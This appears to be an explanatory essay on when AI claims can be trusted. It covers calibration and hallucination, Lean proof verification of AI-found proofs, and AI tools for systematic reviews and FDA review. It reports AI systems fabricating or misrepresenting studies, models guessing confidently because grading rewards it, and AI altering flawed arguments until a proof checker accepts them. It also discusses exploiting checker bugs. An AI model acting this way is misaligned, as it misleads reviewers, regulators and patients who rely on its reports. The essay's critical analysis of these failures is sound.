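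|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% for all 100 | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 100 | 20 |
| Quotes the base rate | 80% for all 100 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells claims apart | 95% for 80 claims, 20% for the other 20 | 0 | 0.07 | 80 | 4 |

The source in the bottom row is right about 76 of the 80 claims it endorses at 95%, and 4 of the 20 claims it doubts are true. It has the same ECE as the source that quotes the base rate, but a different Brier score. An agency should therefore ask for both measures, or for the diagram with the number of claims at each point.

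Readers can easily correct for an AI's overconfidence once somebody has measured it. If only 80 of every 100 claims that the AI endorses at 95% are true, readers can treat 95% as 80%. This correction turns the source in the top row into the one below it, but it doesn't show which 20 claims are false.

As with accuracy, good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for drugs with new mechanisms. Suppose an AI endorses 200 drugs, each with 90% confidence. Of the 100 with familiar mechanisms, 99 are effective, compared with 81 of the 100 with new mechanisms. In total, 180 of the 200 drugs are effective, which matches the AI's 90% confidence, but that confidence is too low for the familiar drugs and too high for the new ones.

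### Why language models are confidently wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes asking three popular language models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave an answer, but none had the right title or year. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these, or an invented reference to a clinical trial, hallucinations.

Errors begin in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce errors even if every document were correct. For example, nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that saw the date once, or never, has little basis for choosing it over the 364 wrong ones, though it can easily produce a plausible date. The researchers also prove that a model that cannot reliably tell valid statements from plausible errors will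 generate errors, at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Biology and similar drugs give some indication of whether a heart drug works, but the number of deaths in one arm of a small trial is arbitrary in this way, and a verdict on the drug may depend on that number.

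*Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, explains that this line of theory uses an odd definition of "fact", which is any statement the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia, for example, hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, an AI hallucinates when it correctly infers something nobody has written down, but not when it repeats a mistaken trial result that was published. The theory explains why models make things up, but a model that never did so could still be wrong about a drug when the published literature is wrong.

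Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, it gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Students also guess in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their test scores will tend to keep the version that guesses instead of answering "I don't know".

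Their proposed repair is to deduct points for errors and to say how many in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, since it expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. One that is 80% sure should abstain, since it expects to lose a full point.

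Under this rule, the overconfident AI from the table would answer all 100 questions, gain 80 points, lose 180 and finish at −100, while a system that said "I don't know" to everything would score 0. The penalty gives developers a reason to fix the overconfidence, but it cannot make a model abstain well unless the model has a usable estimate of p.

OpenAI's comparison of two models, published alongside the paper in September 2025, shows how much ordinary scoring can miss. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, both would score far below zero. Both models are old now, but the same problem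 with scoring applies to newer ones.

The MAI-DxO study requires the system to commit to a diagnosis in every case, and its headline accuracy counts a dangerous misdiagnosis the same as a near miss. MAI-DxO tracks its certainty and commits once that passes a threshold, but accuracy alone does not show whether it was less certain in the 17% of hard cases it got wrong. A hospital would want to know this before letting the system work without a doctor, because uncertain cases can be referred to a human, but confident errors would go unreviewed.

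### Where the 95% comes from

When a chatbot writes that it is 95% confident, the model produces that number in the same way as the rest of the sentence. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as another measure of the model's confidence in answer B.

These internal probabilities can be very well calibrated after pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the word that actually came next, and as with the Brier score, the best strategy is to give each word its true frequency. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automated graders rate highly. This rewards the model for favouring whichever answer scores best, and does much less to keep the right amount of probability on the others.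 The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the model's ECE on multiple-choice exam questions as 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training, about ten times as high. That is one model from 2023, and a developer could also use post-training to reward good calibration, so current models may not have the same problem to the same degree.

After post-training, the confidence a model states in words may be a better guide to its accuracy than its internal probabilities are. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that this was often true of several chat models of the time.

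For longer answers, the internal probabilities are also harder to interpret. "The drug lowers mortality" and "patients on the drug live longer" make nearly the same claim, and when a model splits its probability between them, the claim may appear uncertain when only the wording is. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) addresses this by asking the model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If the answers differ widely in meaning, they are probably made up. But if the model learned the same error from many documents, it will repeat the error every time, and the answer will look certain. For the heart drug, this method might well catch an invented trial, but it would miss a bias that runs through the whole published literature.

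A hospital or agency that buys access to a commercial model may see only the model's text. It can then judge how likely an answer is to be right only from a confidence figure in the text or from how well the answers agree when it repeats the question. It still has to check whichever signal it uses against cases with known answers.

### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses such known cases to give a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence figure. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%.

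Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses are certain. For each, it scores the AI's error, for example as 1 minus the probability the AI gave the true diagnosis. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new patient, the hospital lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cutoff. If she resembles the past patients, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs, so the list has at least a 90% chance of including that diagnosis. The list may grow with the difficulty of the case, from one diagnosis to eight, for example.

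The guarantee holds even if the AI's own probabilities are poorly calibrated. A poor model's lists still include the right answer 90% of the time, but they are too long to be useful. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the heart drug works, giving a list with both answers is the same as not answering.

The 90% is an average over all patients, so the AI may be right less often when its list has only one entry. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients get a list of one, which is right for 41 of them, and the other 50 get a longer list, which contains the true diagnosis for 49. The overall rate is still 90%, but the AI is right for only 82% of the patients with a list of one. The hospital would have to measure accuracy separately for these patients before letting the AI sign off on them without a doctor.

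The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the new case in with the old ones, only chance differences would set it apart. Patients who walk into the same clinic next month may come close to meeting this assumption. The journal's puzzle cases and the people in an emergency waiting room do not, so a cutoff based on one group would come with no guarantee for the other. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a difference by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new one, provided they know how the two groups differ and have enough similar cases. For the first heart drug in its class, there may be no similar cases to weight.

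## When can a claim be checked without trusting whoever made it?

Reliability diagrams and conformal prediction both need past cases with known answers. Some claims need no track record because they come with something that makes them easy to check. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying the factors 89 and 97, regardless of who supplied them. Computer scientists call the two factors a certificate. A certificate can be very hard to find even when it is easy to check.

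A reader should be able to check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it, since every step follows from earlier ones by rules that any trained reader can apply. In practice, some proofs are too long for anyone to check every step.

### Proofs too long for referees

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from start to finish, and nobody had gone through this one. He argued that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on something like an experiment with a machine, and so was changing what mathematicians mean by proof. Another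 philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying a proof is only how people find out whether they have one, so a better method could replace it.

Referees had the same difficulty with Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After about four years, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005 anyway. Nobody could tell how well calibrated that 99% was, because referees rarely put a number on their confidence.

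Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he led a team that wrote out the entire proof in a language a computer could check. They finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. AI has since made this kind of work much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

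### How a proof checker works

Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, is a programming language for writing both statements and proofs. Here is a tiny theorem in it, that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement. P and Q are propositions, h is a proof that both hold, and the conclusion is Q ∧ P, where ∧ means "and". The part after `:=` is the proof object. h.2 is the second half of h, which proves Q, and h.1 is the first half, which proves P. The brackets combine them into a proof of Q ∧ P.

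Everything in Lean has a type. The number 3 can have the type "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A small program called the kernel works out the type of the proof object, piece by piece, and compares it with the formal statement. Here the pieces prove Q and then P, as the statement requires, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If someone had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the first piece would prove P where the statement needs Q, and the kernel would reject it. A research-level proof contains a vast number of such steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way.

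People seldom write proof objects by hand. They use programs that search for a proof and build the object, or they ask an AI to do it. Lecture notes from MIT call this "untrusted search". The search can take an absurd route or contain bugs, as Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out, but its output counts as a theorem only if the checker accepts it.

For the same reason, the author's honesty doesn't matter. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a procedure that should withstand deliberate cheating. The person checking the proof writes the theorem statement in a separate file. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment and exports it as plain data. Outside that environment, it tests whether Lean's kernel accepts the proof and whether its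 theorem matches the one in the file.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero. Claimed proofs appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in all, with no paper to referee. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years.

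The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up one line of Lean. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½, written in Lean as `s.re = 1 / 2`. The statement excludes the negative even numbers because mathematicians have long known about the zeros there. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point too.

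This statement is part of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and Alpöge did not write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the work behind it more than a year earlier. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose a convenient version of the problem.

Most of the checks took less than a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists those that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished by 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement. All the files compiled. His copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out tampering with the definitions. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because Lean lets authors add their own, and a cheat could add the result itself as an axiom. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and so did separate checkers, including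 nanoda, which took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche, which took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It based this on four findings: the statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and two independent tools had compared the statements.

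*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another full check, which Michael Rubinstein ran at the University of Waterloo and completed on 21 November without errors. The check covered all five theorems that Alpöge had released, including the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A day later, Rubinstein reported that it proved the same five statements and that six kernels had accepted it.

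Claude found the proof with Alpöge, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude also wrote con-leche, under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. Claude's involvement would be a serious conflict of interest if anyone had needed to take its word for the result. But Chris Bailey developed nanoda independently, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and rerun the checkers.

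### Bugs in the checker

A proof checker removes the need to trust the author, but people still have to trust the checker. In July 2026, that trust was misplaced for a few days. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Two checkers, Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, accepted the disproof.

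*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the disproof was invalid. It relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, so the same bug could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis or its opposite. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. The current version of Nanoda no longer had its bug and would have caught the false proof.

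People disagree about whether a second checker is worth having. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written just after the incident, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI cybersecurity system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, so they show that a second checker can help, but not how often it does in ordinary use. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. Adding checkers that share a design does little to reduce such correlated errors.

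Con-leche was a response to these bugs. It comes with a proof, checked by Lean's official kernel, that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The compiler for con-leche could still have a bug, so Breitner produced con-ron, a version in another programming language that relies on a different compiler. Durán and Formanek could not say where the chain of checks on a simulation ends, but here the chain ends with a few public programs and assumptions that most of mathematics already relies on. This is still a form of trust in machines, as Tymoczko said, but these programs check thousands of unrelated proofs and many people try to break them, whereas Appel and Haken's program was used for only one proof.

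In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. AI agents have been writing very large Lean proofs for only about a year, so his experience is weak evidence about what later agents will do.

### Checking that the statement is the intended one

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

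Trying to prove a false statement by mistake is fairly harmless, because it has no valid proof and somebody would eventually notice. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. "Every patient over 120 in the trial survived" is true of any trial with no patients that old, and a checker would accept a proof of it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 theorems, out of the 290 that came with code, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

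Checking the statement alone can also be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line using a library that experts have vetted. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

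A checked Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates a flawed argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. The theorem in Lean is then proved, but anyone who builds on the written argument may be relying on the flaw.

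### Truth and understanding

Miller's *Communicating and trusting proofs* identifies two purposes of a proof, which are to certify that a theorem is true and to explain why. A person who reads and checks a proof usually gets both. In November 2026, two days after the announcement, mathematicians had better grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis than for believing most published theorems, but they had no complete explanation that a person could read. Rubinstein had begun one with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and derived the Riemann hypothesis from 13 further claims in classical terms, none of which it proved outright.

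For its 2027 conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason that AI makes it much easier to produce papers that solve important problems but that their authors don't understand. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must be visible and do the talking. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

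STOC requires a video partly to limit submissions. It received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. Requiring a video discourages people from submitting in bulk, as does a new limit of five papers per author. But STOC also says that a talk is little use if the speaker cannot answer basic questions about it, which would be a reason to require the video even if few papers arrived. The video is not allowed to supply a proof that the paper lacks, so it adds nothing to the case that the theorem is true. STOC will turn away a correct theorem if its author explains it badly, so truth is clearly not its only criterion.

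STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and makes them responsible for the submission. Reviewers who use AI remain responsible for their reviews. A proof checker can therefore provide nearly all the evidence that an expert's sign-off does, while people keep the rest of the job, including responsibility for the work.

Doctors often manage with less understanding than mathematicians want. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Still, a cardiologist who knows why a drug works can make a better guess about whether it will help a patient unlike those in the trial.

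### Which parts of a medical claim have a certificate

A kernel checks that a conclusion follows from its premises. For the Riemann hypothesis, the premises are axioms that nearly every mathematician accepts. For the heart drug, they include how many patients died, whether chance alone decided who got the drug, and whether anyone hid an unfavourable trial. Someone could prove in Lean that a statistical test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time if doctors assign patients at random, but checking whether the doctors did so requires evidence of what happened in the hospitals.

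Parts of the AI's report on the drug could still come with certificates. Suppose the AI reports that 200 of 2,000 patients died on the drug and 250 of 2,000 died on a placebo, so the drug cut the risk of death by 20%.

| Part of the report | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% reduction | Divide 10% by 12.5% | Whether the death counts are right |
| The margin of error | Rerun the statistical code on the trial data | Whether this was the right analysis |
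| A cited earlier trial | Look it up in a journal or registry | Whether it supports the claim |
| The choice of deaths as the main outcome | Compare it with the plan registered before the trial | Whether patients and doctors care more about something else |
| The death counts | No certificate, though inspectors can compare a sample with hospital records | Errors and fraud outside the sample |
| The drug will lower mortality in future patients | No certificate, because no document can settle what will happen to them | Nearly everything the FDA wants to know |

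The registered plan, like the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, fixes what counts as success before anyone has the result, which makes it much harder to swap in an easier claim afterwards. A plan in ordinary English is more open to interpretation than a line of Lean, so a person may have to judge whether the analysis followed it.

Rerunning the code also requires the patients' data, which a company may keep confidential. If it does, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the data, even though the calculation is mechanical. Some checks need only the published figures, but they can reveal an error and can't confirm that a result is correct. For example, if 20 patients each rate their pain with a whole number, the average cannot be 3.48, because the ratings would have to add up to 69.6.

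An agency could require an AI to supply its code, calculations and sources even if it had a good record, because checking them takes little work. Kosmos already links each statement to code or a paper, but in the small audit of its reports, its syntheses held up less often than its other statements. A reader can rerun an analysis from linked code but can't use such a link to establish that several findings together mean a drug works.

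## Can an AI tell from existing medical knowledge whether a drug works?

An AI that endorses a heart drug may be summarizing trial results or predicting them. If large trials have already measured the drug's effect on deaths, the AI has to find the trials, read them correctly and combine their results. If nobody has run such trials, it has to predict what they would show from laboratory work, similar drugs and other published evidence. Its report might read the same in both cases, with the same stated confidence of 95%. AI systems are now good at much of the first task, but the second is far harder, mostly because of gaps in the medical literature.

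### How reviewers combine existing studies

To find out what all the trials of a drug show together, researchers write a systematic review. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) explains that the team first writes a protocol that sets the question and the rules for including studies. The team then searches databases, screens every record against those rules, extracts data from the studies that qualify, judges how well each was done, and combines the results statistically. This often takes more than a year, much of it spent screening tens of thousands of records to find a handful of studies.

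The statistical step is called meta-analysis. Suppose a large trial found that the heart drug cut the death rate by 2 percentage points, give or take 2.4, and a smaller trial found a cut of 5 points, give or take 4.8. A standard method weights each trial by 1 divided by the square of its margin of error, so the large trial counts four times as much as the small one:

(4 × 2 + 1 × 5) ÷ 5 = 2.6 points

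The pooled margin of error is about 2.1 points. The plausible range therefore runs from 0.5 to 4.7 and excludes zero, which makes the result statistically significant. Now suppose the reviewers missed a third trial, as large as the first, in which the death rate was 1 point higher on the drug. With that trial included, the estimate becomes

(4 × 2 + 1 × 5 − 4 × 1) ÷ 9 = 1.0 point

with a margin of 1.6, so the drug may do nothing at all. A single overlooked trial can change the conclusion of a review.

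A human reviewer who screens abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, though most of the errors are minor. Careful teams have two people do each step independently and then resolve any disagreements.

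### AI systems that do the reviewing

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, first released in June 2025 by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues, tests an AI reviewer called otto-SR. The system uses language models to screen articles, extract data and judge each study's risk of bias. Cao's team compared its screening and extraction with those of graduate-level human researchers.

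| Task | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 records of which 50 were relevant, otto-SR would find about 48 and the humans about 41. Each would also wrongly include around 200 irrelevant records.

These scores depend on how the researchers decided what was correct. For screening, they used the decisions that reviewers had made in five existing reviews after reading the full articles. The human figure of 81.7% therefore partly measures how often two groups of people disagree, and any mistakes in the original reviews count as correct answers. The standard for data extraction was stricter, because blinded adjudicators checked and corrected the original reviewers' extractions before they were used for scoring.

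The researchers then had otto-SR redo and update all 12 reviews from one issue of the database of Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous systematic reviews. In a conference abstract of the same title, Cao reports that this took two days and would traditionally take about 12 work-years. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra studies may be newer than those reviews. The pooled results changed enough to matter in three reviews, with two gaining a statistically significant effect and one losing it.

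The AI did not produce those three changes alone. According to the later version of the paper, two people reviewed every discrepancy before the results went into the meta-analyses. The two days probably don't include their time. The original abstract, which appears in otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, concluded that language models could conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The later version drops both phrases. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers have not released the system, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

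Other teams report similar accuracy. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, November 2026), an abstract from Pfizer and the AI company Elicit, compared Elicit's tool with published Cochrane reviews. The tool's search found 95.0% of the studies included in those reviews, and the tool kept 96.9% of relevant papers when screening abstracts and 99.5% when screening full texts. A study has to pass all three stages to reach the meta-analysis. If the losses are independent, about 92% of studies would, so the tool would lose roughly one in twelve.

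*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year programme covering more than 51,000 extracted data points. It found that nearly everything the AI extracted was accurate, but that the AI left more out when a study had many subgroups, a lot of data, or findings that were not statistically significant. Leaving out non-significant findings would tilt a review in the drug's favour, because the missing results would tend to be the disappointing ones. The paper calls AI "a very strong augmentation tool" but "not yet" an independent agent.

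### Who answers for a review

In a statement by Flemyng and colleagues, Cochrane and three similar organisations say that review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review. They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, keep it under human oversight, and remain responsible for both the result and the decision to use AI. So if an author relies on otto-SR and it misses a trial, the author is responsible for the omission.

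Guidance that Cochrane helped to produce, released in March 2026, sorts uses of AI by task and type of tool. Some outputs are acceptable as they stand, while others, such as a drafted protocol, need a full check by a person. For screening and data extraction, the review team must test the tool within its own review and show that it does well enough, after which nobody has to reread every decision. In effect, measured performance can replace a person's inspection, but only if it was measured in the review in question.

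The guidance is strictest about the final step. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarizes it as not allowing a language model to combine numerical results across studies, though a model may write the analysis code if the authors document it. Thomas and Hair, in their slides *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, make the general point that "Summarisation is not synthesis". Kosmos's weak results on syntheses support that view. Having a model write the code for a meta-analysis instead has the advantage that anyone can rerun it.

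Many published evaluations of these tools come from the companies that make them, so Cochrane is running its own. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) uses the design of drug trials that test several treatments against one shared control group and drop the ones that fail. In this study, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the usual procedure with two trained people. Cochrane picked two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and will use them on 10 to 15 real updates of Cochrane reviews.

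According to Gartlehner's slides, the study drops a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of its margin of error is below 95%. It also drops a tool if more than 3% of the data it extracts contain major errors, meaning errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion. These thresholds come from surveys of what users expect of AI and from an earlier study. They are demanding enough that the human researchers in the otto-SR study, who found 81.7% of the relevant studies, might well have failed the first rule. Gartlehner also discloses that his employer, RTI International, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge. In September 2026, Cochrane expected findings later that year.

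### The FDA's own assistant

FDA staff have used a language-model assistant called Elsa since June 2025. When it announced Elsa, the FDA described it as a tool for reading, writing and summarising, and said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols. From the start, some employees said Elsa was accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*).

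The following month, CNN spoke to six current and former employees, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Three had found Elsa useful for tasks like meeting notes, but three said it made up studies and misrepresented real ones. When staff asked how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, it confidently gave wrong answers. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said. An FDA spokesman replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on people who had never used the current version. The agency conceded that Elsa could hallucinate, like other language models.

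Staff once had to collect documents and feed them into Elsa by hand. Athni's *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (2026) reports that Elsa 4.0, which the FDA released in May 2026, can search a platform that merges more than 40 of the agency's data systems. The underlying model also changed, from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) explains that Elsa now draws on databases of trusted documents, a technique called retrieval that is meant to reduce hallucinations.

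Retrieval should make invented studies rarer and easier to spot, because a reviewer can open the document that Elsa cites. It helps less with misreadings, since a tool can link to a real document that doesn't support its answer, as some of the legal research tools did. Athni adds that one mistake on a shared platform can spread through a whole review. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told BioPharma Dive that she doesn't believe the agency uses Elsa for final decisions, and that the agency should say more about how it uses the tool.

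### A well-supported idea that killed patients

Even an AI that reads medical research without error can only report what researchers have measured. In the 1980s, cardiologists had good reasons to believe that certain drugs would save lives after a heart attack. Survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively, and many doctors prescribed drugs of this type to do so.

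The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its design favoured the drugs. Patients first tried them, and only those whose extra beats were suppressed were then randomly assigned to continue the drug or take a placebo. The investigators thought harm so unlikely that they originally planned a one-sided statistical test, which can detect only a benefit.

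Debra Echt and colleagues published the results for the two drugs in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

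Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as doctors wanted. But they also slow electrical signals in the heart, and in heart muscle short of blood, this slowing can probably trigger the fatal rhythms the drugs were supposed to prevent.

A careful AI relying on the literature of 1986 might have hesitated to endorse these drugs. Doctors knew that they could sometimes cause arrhythmias, and an earlier trial of a related drug had recorded somewhat more deaths on the drug than on placebo, though few enough that chance could explain the difference. A well-calibrated AI might therefore have put the chance of benefit at 60%, where an enthusiastic cardiologist would have said 90%. That estimate would have been an improvement and a good argument for running the trial.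 But the AI could not have learned from further reading that the drugs more than doubled the death rate, because nobody had yet given them to enough patients and compared the deaths with those in a fair comparison group.

### What the literature leaves out

Some of the missing evidence exists but has not been published. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug of the same broad type, in just under a hundred heart attack patients. Nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers put the difference down to chance, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993. By then the researchers thought their trial might have given an early warning of what CAST found.

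Unpublished trials distort the evidence in whole fields. A 2008 study by Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published all but one of those. The companies left 22 of the other 36 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and published three as negative. Anyone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

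An AI could notice that a registered trial never reported its results, or that the small published trials look suspiciously good, and lower its confidence accordingly. But it could not fill in the missing results. An AI with access to the FDA's files would be better placed, because companies have to submit trials to the FDA that they never publish, so the data an AI can search may matter more than its intelligence.

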